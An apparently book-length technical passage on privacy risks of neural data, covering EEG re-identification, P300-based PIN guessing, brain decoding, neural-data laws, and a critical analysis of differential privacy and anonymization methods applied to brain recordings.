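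The evidence that EEG can identify people is mixed. Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Subject Identification and Open-Set Rejection Across Paradigms*, trained programs on the earlier part of a recording session with 95 people and tested them on the later part. The best programs named the right person about 98% of the time from four seconds of signal. When the programs also had to reject strangers, with a threshold meant to let through 1% of them, they correctly named only 52% to 77% of the people they knew. On a second session, with 60 people to choose from, accuracy fell to between 1.9% and 5.4%, compared with 1.7% for guessing. The programs had probably learned a good deal about the first session's recording conditions, such as how the electrodes sat on each head.

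Two months later, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, reported a very different result. Their attack, trained on one session in which 54 people imagined making movements, linked 90.8% of the trials from a later session to the right person. It used the way signals at different electrodes vary together, while Chen's best programs used the strength of each brain rhythm at each electrode. That may explain part of the gap, but Chen's team also tried neural networks on the raw signal, which contains both kinds of information, and those failed too. The recordings came from different datasets, so the cause remains unclear. Anyone publishing EEG data should plan for the higher figure, because an attacker can try every method and keep the one that works.

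### Guessing a secret

A headset app can also show its user pictures and record the brain's response. Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested whether a malicious app could learn secrets this way. They relied on the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person sees something that stands out as meaningful to them, such as their own name in a list.

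Twenty-eight students wore a 14-electrode Emotiv headset, sold for a few hundred dollars. Each student first counted how often a certain digit appeared on a screen, which trained a program to recognise that student's P300. The students then memorised a random four-digit PIN and were told they would later have to enter its first digit. They watched the digits 0 to 9 flash up 16 times each, which took about 90 seconds. The program's first guess at the digit was right for about 20% of the students, compared with 10% by chance.

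The attack did better on the month of birth, where the first guess was right almost 60% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Measured by entropy, the best program removed 43% of the attacker's uncertainty about the month, leaving about as much as in a choice between four equally likely months. For most of the other secrets, it removed only 10% to 20%. The attack failed outright when the researchers flashed the logos of ten banks, because the students recognised all of them.

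Later attacks required less from the victim or used better equipment. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Xia, Duch and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack by Frank and colleagues that flashed images for less than 13.3 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice, and still cut the attacker's uncertainty by over 20%. Another, by Neupane and colleagues, showed no images and recorded people's brain activity while they typed. Mandal and colleagues report that it had a success rate of 31% to 48% per PIN digit. In *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues confirmed that an attacker can recover part of a PIN but found it hard to recover all of it.

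Xia and colleagues also list traits that researchers have inferred from brain activity, including alcohol use disorder and age group from EEG, and smoking from fMRI. Such results are easy to overstate. *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER* (2026) reports that the features researchers use to recognise emotions can also re-identify a participant about 99% of the time within a session. If the same people appear in the training and test data, a program can therefore recognise a person and repeat the label it learned for them, without learning anything about the trait.

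### Decoding speech and images

Decoding programs try to recover what a person is hearing, seeing, saying or imagining. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people with fMRI while each listened to 16 hours of stories. For a new story, a language model proposed possible next words, and a second model predicted the brain activity each would cause. The program kept the wording whose predicted activity best matched the scan. The output usually gave the gist of the story in different words, and the method also worked to some extent when people silently imagined telling a story.

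In 2024 Paul Scotti and colleagues used fMRI to generate images resembling the photographs a person was looking at. They had first trained their program on seven other people, so it needed only one hour of scans from a new person, while earlier programs had used up to 40 hours.

Implanted electrodes give a much clearer signal. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with up to 74% accuracy. Their program also decoded some of the numbers participants thought of as they silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say anything. As a safeguard, the researchers tested a version that ignored inner speech until the user thought of a password.

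In November 2026, Mandal and colleagues reported similar success with a consumer headset. They recorded 20 people who read digits aloud or listened to them. Using only four electrodes at the left front of the head, their program identified spoken digits with 87.85% accuracy and heard digits with 86.20%, against 10% for guessing. They calculate that an attacker would recover a four-digit PIN about 60% of the time if errors on different digits were independent.

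The way the researchers tested the digits does not support that figure. The headset takes 128 samples a second, and each spoken digit gave 119 samples. The researchers pooled the samples from all the recordings and set aside 20% of them for testing, instead of setting aside whole utterances. A typical utterance therefore had about 95 samples in the training data and 24 in the test data. Consecutive samples are only 8 milliseconds apart and look nearly alike, and a test sample had a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training data. The program could score well by matching a sample to its neighbours and copying their label, which an attacker could not do with a new PIN because none of its samples would be in the training data.

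Their 95% accuracy at recognising the wearer's gender has the same flaw, and the same 16 people also appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers accept that signals from the face and jaw muscles almost certainly helped with the spoken digits too. They tested their speech detector properly, training it on the first half of each session and running it on the second half. It found 77% of the utterances, and about 30% of its detections were false alarms. So an app could probably tell when a seated wearer is speaking, but the experiment doesn't show that it could tell what they say.

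### Why decoding is not a reconstruction attack

Researchers often speak of "reconstructing" an image or a sentence from brain activity, but this is not a reconstruction attack. A reconstruction attack recovers individuals' secrets from totals that combine many people's data, whereas decoding someone's brain activity or guessing her PIN from her P300 starts from her own signal. Neither is a membership attack, because the attacker is not trying to find out whether anyone's record is in a dataset.

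Suppose a company trains a decoder on 1,000 volunteers with differential privacy and a small ε. The guarantee limits what the decoder reveals about each volunteer's recordings, but not what it reveals about a customer who puts on the headset, because that comes from her own signal. The same limitation applies to the earlier example of the network that predicted sexual orientation from photographs. To protect the customer, someone would have to change her signal before it reaches the company, for instance by adding noise to it.

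Identifying a person from a neural recording is closer to a membership attack, because an imaging centre that finds a patient's scan in a public dataset learns that she took part in the study. But the centre finds the match by comparing two complete recordings, as Sweeney compared two lists, and it also gets the rest of the patient's entry.

A true membership attack on neural data becomes possible once a curator publishes averages or a trained model. If Finn's group had published the average of each connection over its 126 participants, the test on averages would, by the earlier formula, separate participants from outsiders by √(36,000/126), or about 17 standard deviations. This assumes that the connections are independent and that a second scan of the same person gives identical values. Neither assumption holds, so the separation would be much smaller, but a laboratory cannot assume that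 group averages are harmless.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tested both kinds of risk on three large EEG models. These models turn a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use in place of the raw signal. A likelihood-ratio membership attack on classifiers built on the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.50 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. An attacker could still estimate from the embeddings how strong the different rhythms were in a person's recording, even for people whose data the attacker had not trained on. A company that ran only the membership test could wrongly conclude that the embeddings were safe to share.

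### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments depended on the participants' cooperation. Martinovic and colleagues asked their participants to stay relaxed, since blinking and other face movements disturb the signal, and described them as partly cooperating. Tang's participants could make the decoder much less accurate by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. A person wearing a headset at home would move more, but would have no reason to resist an app they did not suspect.

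Programs also usually need training on each person. Tang's decoder performed barely better than chance when he trained it on other people's scans. This requirement is becoming easier to meet, since Scotti needed only one hour of scans. An app that collects data from the same account for months can meet it even more easily.

The signal also drifts between sessions, and correcting for the drift takes fresh data. *Interpretable Spectral Features for Cross-Session EEG Biometric Identification and Verification* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports on recordings of 14 people on two days. A program trained on the first day's recordings identified the right person 44.8% of the time on the second day. After retraining with a small share of the second day's recordings, labelled with people's names, it was right 98.7% of the time. A headset company has such labels if its users log in, but a stranger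 trying to identify an unnamed recording does not.

Matching already published scans or EEG recordings is therefore the most practical of these attacks, because it needs no cooperation and has no time limit. Secrets are harder to get, and reading a person's words still requires a scanner or an implant.

### Legal protection

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive data covered by their consumer privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. The laws differ in scope. Colorado's covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it seems not to cover an app that uses neural data to guess its user's PIN. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a nonbinding recommendation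 on the ethics of neurotechnology, which calls on governments to protect mental privacy. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) notes that many proposals on brain privacy never define "brain data", and that some definitions include the brain's structure while others cover only its activity. Under the narrower definitions, an ordinary anatomical scan would have no special protection.

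## Adding noise to neural recordings

Adding noise can limit what neural data reveal to anyone who gets them, but how well it works depends on what the data holder releases. Suppose a headset company has recordings from 10,000 customers. It could publish the average share of the night that they spend in deep sleep, train a program on their recordings to recognise drowsiness, or pass one customer's own recording to an app that she has installed. Differential privacy suits the average and the program, because both combine many people's data and need not depend much on any one person. It does not suit the single recording, which depends entirely on her.

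In the sleep example, releasing the average requires far less noise than releasing one customer's figure. Each figure is a share of the night between 0% and 100%, so replacing one customer's figure changes the average of 10,000 by at most 0.01 percentage points. With ε = 1, Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014 points is enough to hide her. Releasing her own figure with the same guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of about 141 points, because replacing her data could change the result by the full 100 points.

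A better mechanism cannot remove this conflict. The guarantee for a single recording requires that any other possible recording would have been about as likely to produce the same output, but a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a device, needs recordings of different intentions to produce different outputs. Suppose a wheelchair turns left or right depending on which hand its user imagines moving, and each recording gets noise with ε = 1 before it reaches the chair's software. The earlier limit on guessing coin-toss secrets applies to the software as well as to an attacker, so if both directions are equally likely, the chair turns the correct way at most 73% of the time. Getting 99% of turns correct takes an ε of at least 4.6 per turn, which adds up to 460 over a hundred turns.

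### Seventeen patients

Sadiq and Toorani (2026), in *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization*, tried to release individual records from a clinical dataset of 122 EEG recordings from only 17 patients. For each of 33 channels, they calculated 11 features, such as the strength of each brain rhythm, and averaged them over all of a patient's recordings. This reduced each patient's data to a list of 363 numbers and made the patient the unit of privacy.

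They rescaled the numbers and clipped each list to a length of at most 2. Two lists of length 2 can point in opposite directions, so replacing one patient can change the released table by a distance of up to 4. At this sensitivity, ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000 require adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 14.9 to every number.

A signal of length 2 spread over 363 numbers gives each a typical size of 2/√363, or about 0.105, so the noise is about 142 times as large as the signal. In decibels, calculated as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of signal divided by noise, the ratio is −43, close to the −42.96 that Sadiq and Toorani measured. Even at ε = 20, which guarantees very little privacy, the noise is 11 times as large as the signal, and the correlation between the noisy numbers and the originals was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

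They also trained a small neural network to pick out the five patients with epilepsy, testing it on each patient after training it on the other 16. With the original features, it classified 12 of the 17 correctly, the same number it would have got right by calling nobody epileptic, though it found three of the five. With normal noise at ε = 10, it called all 17 epileptic. This experiment is too small to measure how much the noise worsens classification. The researchers drew the noise only once for each setting, and they chose the network's decision threshold using the same patients they tested it on.

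Any two possible lists are at most 4 apart, and at ε = 1 the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of 14.9. Someone who sees one noisy list and has to choose between two equally likely originals can therefore be right at most 55% of the time. If half the patients have epilepsy, a diagnostic program given only a patient's noisy list will also be right at most 55% of the time, however good it is.

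### How many patients an average needs

A curator who publishes only the average of *n* patients' lists can add much less noise, because one patient can change that average by a distance of at most 4/*n*. The noise on each number then falls to 14.9/*n*. With 17 patients the noise is 0.88, still eight times the largest typical signal of 0.105. With about 1,400 patients it falls to 0.0105, a tenth of that signal.

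That is the most favourable case, because an average reaches 0.105 only if every patient's list points the same way. Sadiq and Toorani centred each feature on the median patient, so a real average would be closer to zero. Researchers would also usually want to compare groups, such as patients with and without epilepsy. If the difference were a fifth of the most favourable signal, each group would need about 7,000 patients for the same relative accuracy.

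The stage at which the curator adds the noise also matters. If the curator releases a table with noise in every patient's list and readers average it themselves, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. Readers would then need about 2 million patients to match the accuracy of the curator's average of 1,400. The local model has the same drawback.

### Two flaws in the calibration

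Sadiq and Toorani also tested Laplace noise, which seemed to preserve much more of the data, with a correlation of 0.34 at ε = 20. But they had set it for a sensitivity of 4, the Euclidean length of the largest change, whereas Laplace noise has to cover the sum of the absolute changes in all the numbers. A list with 0.105 in every place and one with −0.105 in every place differ by 0.21 in each of 363 numbers, which adds up to 76.2. The noise was therefore 19 times too small, and a setting labelled ε = 1 guaranteed only ε = 19. Sadiq and Toorani describe this weakness, give the correct value and do not claim a formal guarantee for these results.

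The other flaw also affects the normal noise. The rescaling uses each feature's median and spread across the 17 patients, which are private data. The median of 17 values is the ninth highest, so it belongs to one patient. Replacing that patient can shift everybody's rescaled numbers, but the noise is calibrated to hide a change in only one patient's list. If all 17 lists changed as much as the clipping allows, the sensitivity would be 16.5 instead of 4. A curator can avoid the problem by taking the scaling values from public recordings or by using part of the privacy budget to estimate them.

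### Noise sent by radio

Most commercial headsets do not let outsiders change their software, so a school or employer could not easily add noise to the recordings on the device. *E-MagDiP* (Kalupahana, Ranjan and Peh, 2026) describes a way to add it from across the room, using a transmitter that broadcasts a radio signal whose strength varies at random. The headset's electrode wires pick up the signal like an antenna, so the noise is in the recording before the headset stores or sends anything. Other researchers had used the same effect to attack headsets by feeding them false brain waves.

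The method is meant for computing group statistics, such as how attentive a class is. Each headset adds only part of the noise needed, and the parts add up when a server combines the recordings. The privacy guarantee therefore depends on encryption that lets the server compute the total without access to any one person's signal.

In a trial with ten people, the noise in the recordings from a five-channel headset averaged 28.8 microvolts, compared with 21.5 from the headset's own electronics at a setting that left in their natural noise. A program used the ten people's combined signals to identify which of four flickering lights they were looking at. It was right 69.4% of the time with the radio noise and 72.5% without it.

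Kalupahana and colleagues calculate an ε of 120.63 for the ten people in the trial and extrapolate an ε of 38.12 for a group of 100. They did not put headsets on 100 people, but they played 100 stored recordings through a simulator to check that the radio noise stayed about the same.

An ε of 38.12 allows an attacker's odds on a guess to grow by a factor of up to e^38.12, or about 36 quadrillion. An attacker who thought some fact about a pupil had a one-in-a-billion chance of being true could become practically certain of it. The guarantee keeps an attacker from reaching even odds only if they started below about one in 36 quadrillion, which is lower than anyone would start for a fact worth hiding.

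Even the ε of 38.12 comes from using the standard formula for normal noise outside its range. The researchers state the formula as a theorem for ε up to 1, and at much larger values it gives too little noise. Their numbers fit a range of 100 microvolts for each reading and a δ of 0.01. One second of recording contains 1,250 readings, 250 on each of five channels, so one person can change the total by a distance of up to 100 × √1,250, or about 3,500 microvolts. The combined noise from 100 people has a standard deviation of 28.8 × √100, or 288 microvolts. Two possible totals can therefore lie about 12 standard deviations apart, and the exact formula gives an ε of about 103. To claim an ε of 38.12, the researchers would need a δ of about 0.998, which would guarantee almost no privacy.

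This worst-case calculation assumes that a person's readings could be 100 microvolts higher at every instant on every channel. No brain produces that, so the real leak is smaller, but the calculation gives the school no smaller limit to quote to parents. A δ of 0.01 is also far too large for a group of 100.

Using one transmitter creates a further problem, because it sends the same random signal to every headset, while the calculation treats each person's noise as independent. Kalupahana and colleagues assume the attacker has the other participants' recordings, and such an attacker could try to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. They checked for shared noise by comparing two people's recordings. The correlation was 0.37 without the radio, 0.39 with one type of antenna and −0.32 with another, and they concluded that the noise was independent. But the comparison covers only two people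 and mixes the radio noise with everything else in the recordings, so it does not establish whether the noise is independent.

### Why recordings are harder than counts

The guarantee in Kalupahana and colleagues' calculation covers one second. The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of readings, so protecting a whole 45-minute lesson (2,700 seconds) would take 52 times as much noise for the same ε.

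Adding only enough noise to protect each reading separately fails because neighbouring readings are nearly alike. If an attacker averages 250 readings, independent noise shrinks by a factor of about 16, while a slow brain wave stays almost unchanged. The ordinary filters that EEG researchers apply to every recording have much the same effect.

The curator therefore has to choose whether to protect a single moment of a recording or everything a person contributed. Protecting one second could hide whether a driver's attention lapsed at 10:14, but not that he is often drowsy, that he has epilepsy or who he is, because the signs of those recur throughout the recording. Protecting the person covers all of this, but the noise must then hide his entire contribution. Sadiq and Toorani kept that contribution small by reducing each patient's data to one list of averages, which discards the timing that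 a brain-computer interface depends on.

EEG datasets also tend to contain few people. *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses six public datasets, four of which have 16 people or fewer. For the same privacy guarantee, a published average for ten people needs 100 times as much noise as one for 1,000.

Differences between people also increase the noise, because the clipping limit has to accommodate the most unusual recordings. A diagnosis or a command, however, often depends on a change within one person that is much smaller than these differences. Sun and colleagues list individual differences, the large number of measurements and the faintness of the signal among the reasons that noise damages EEG data so readily.

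### Training a model across headsets

Differential privacy should suit a trained model better than individual recordings if the model is trained on many people. Sun and colleagues list earlier projects that combined noise with federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data, to recognise epilepsy and classify sleep stages.

Gül, Gülümser and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification*, tested a much smaller group, of the size that a household or care home might have. Four of the five sites, or clients, each held one person's recordings, and the fifth held 29 pooled recording sessions. The model learned to recognise five mental states, including relaxed, concentrated and drowsy, from four-channel headset recordings. In each round, every client trained its own copy of the model, clipped the resulting changes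 and sent them to a server.

Adding noise to all 23,909 parameters implied an ε of about 100,000 at a noise level the researchers considered usable. They then added noise only to the last layer, whose 325 parameters turn the model's internal features into a choice of mental state, and cut the number of rounds from nine to three. They report an ε of about 10.4 for this version. With the same noise, cutting the rounds to a third can lower ε only about threefold, so much of the drop must come from adding more noise.

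The clients sent the other 23,584 parameters, about 99% of the model, without any noise. Those parameters also depend on the private recordings, so the headline figure of 10.4 does not cover the full model, which has no differential privacy guarantee. Gül and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the unprotected part is still vulnerable to membership attacks and to attempts to rebuild the training data. They recommend either adding noise to the full model or protecting the rest with stronger encryption.

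In the matched comparison, the model's accuracy was 23.9% both with and without noise. Always naming the same state would score 20%, so there was little accuracy for noise to reduce. The model had learned the states in stages and forgotten most of the earlier ones. When the researchers taught it four of the states together without noise, it reached 50.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The small group also gains little from random sampling, which let VaultGemma's developers prove a much lower ε. Gül and colleagues calculated that using each client in a fifth of the rounds lowered ε by only 9%.

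### Protecting nearby signals more than distant ones

A curator who has to release an individual's signal can settle for a weaker promise. In 2013 Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis and colleagues generalised the definition so that the protection depends on how far apart two inputs are. Under metric privacy, as researchers now often call it, a mechanism must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^(ε × *d*(*x*, *x*′)) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

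for every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of outputs. Here *d* is a distance that the curator chooses, and ε is the privacy loss for each unit of that distance. If *d* counts the records in which two datasets differ, this is ordinary differential privacy, including its weaker protection for groups.

Suppose a headset reports the strength of one brain rhythm, which ranges from 0 to 100 microvolts. Ordinary differential privacy with ε = 1 must hide differences across the whole range, which requires Laplace noise with a scale of 100 microvolts. Under metric privacy, the maker could choose a scale of 5 microvolts, so that ε is 0.2 per microvolt. The probability of any given report then differs by a factor of at most 1.5 between strengths 2 microvolts apart, and by a factor of up to 22,000 between strengths 50 microvolts apart.

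Metric privacy leaves large differences visible, and these can be the most sensitive. Brain waves grow much larger during many epileptic seizures, so the report could conceal small changes in the rhythm and still show a seizure. Metric privacy can also hide the information the recording is meant to provide. If two people's recordings differ more than one person's recordings of imagining a left turn and a right turn, noise large enough to hide who the person is will also hide which turn they imagined. The curator would need a distance measure that puts different people close together and different commands far apart, and finding one amounts to separating a person's identity from the task.

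Eye-tracking data raise the same problem. The way people move their eyes can identify them, and what they look at can reveal their interests. A heat map of where 1,000 viewers looked at an advertisement can remain useful after noise is added, because each viewer contributes little to it. But a virtual-reality headset may use its wearer's gaze to select buttons, and enough noise to hide the wearer completely would make it select the wrong ones. *Kaleido*, a system that Jingjie Li and colleagues presented in 2021, hides only differences in gaze position within a chosen radius and only over a chosen stretch of time. A wearer who uses the headset for hours therefore gets less protection for habits that show up throughout the session.

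### Hiding identity without a guarantee

Other researchers alter recordings so that identification programs fail but the recordings can still be used for the intended task. They do not prove a limit on what an attacker can learn, so their methods need testing against attackers who adapt to them.

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, wanted to stop a company from linking a volunteer's sessions, because several sessions together make it easier to detect conditions such as depression. They added a small pattern to each recording that was strongly associated with the person's identity, so that a program trained on the altered recordings would learn to recognise the pattern instead of the brain signal. On seven datasets, average identification accuracy fell from 70.01% to at most 21.36%. In one example, accuracy on the intended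 task, recognising imagined movements, went from 55% to 54%.

Chen and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later pointed out a serious weakness in the test. The earlier team had altered both the recordings the attacker trained on and those the attacker had to identify. Someone who trains on a public dataset and then records a target directly would have an unaltered recording to identify. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test under that condition, the user-wise version of the method, which gives each person one fixed pattern, protected people well in only one of nine combinations of dataset and program. With 109 people and one common type of neural network, identification accuracy was 87.4% without the alteration and 87.7% with it.

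Chen and colleagues designed four new kinds of pattern and tested them only on clean recordings. The patterns lowered average identification accuracy from 76% to between 9% and 13%, and lowered accuracy on the intended task by one or two percentage points. The simplest kind, a fixed piece of random noise for each person, was easy to weaken. An attacker who shifted the recordings slightly in time, or cut them up and shuffled the pieces, could again learn to identify people from them. The more elaborate kinds were harder to weaken, but a time shift raised identification accuracy against one of these kinds back up to 31% among nine people, compared with 11% for guessing.

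All four add an identical pattern to every recording from the same person. If an attacker averaged several hundred of one person's recordings, most of the brain activity would cancel out and the pattern would remain. The attacker could then subtract the pattern from each recording and train on the result. Chen and colleagues did not include this among the transformations they tried.

Retraining also defeats much of the protection in other methods. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) describes a method for anonymising sleep recordings. It cut a program's accuracy at identifying people from 86% to 3%, about the same as guessing, but a new program trained on the anonymised recordings reached 65%. *REAN* (2026) reports a similar result for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The identification rate rose from zero to 59% when a fifth of the attacker's training data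 was anonymised, and to 89% when all of it was. The 89% figure is an upper bound, because it requires a full set of anonymised recordings labelled with people's identities. But if the anonymising software is public, attackers can make labelled examples by running recordings of people they know through it.

Muhaimin and Nagarajan, whose attack linked recordings across sessions, also built a defence that suppresses the information their attack relies on. They warn that attackers can still identify many people from other features of the released signal, and that overestimating such a defence would be worse than having none.

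These methods can make casual re-identification harder while keeping the recordings useful, so a laboratory that has already decided to publish may reasonably use one. However, the laboratory cannot promise participants that the protection will last, because anyone can keep trying new attacks on the public recordings. With differential privacy, by contrast, retraining an attack cannot weaken the guarantee.

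### Sending less of the signal

Parts of a neural recording that never leave the device don't need noise. Howard Chizeck and Tamara Bonaci of the University of Washington proposed a "BCI Anonymizer" based on this principle. Software on the headset, or on a device the user controls, would break the signal into components and pass on only those that an app needs. An app that steers a wheelchair might receive only "left" or "right", so it could not search the recording for signs of illness. Withholding the recording, unlike adding noise to it, need not make the chair less accurate.

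The protection depends on how much the permitted component reveals. Many brain-signal spelling systems flash letters on a screen and look for the P300, the response Martinovic and colleagues used when they tried to guess PINs. An app that is allowed to receive the P300 for each flash could also flash the digits 0 to 9, as they did. The anonymizer would pass on the responses to digits as well as letters, unless it also controlled what the app could show.
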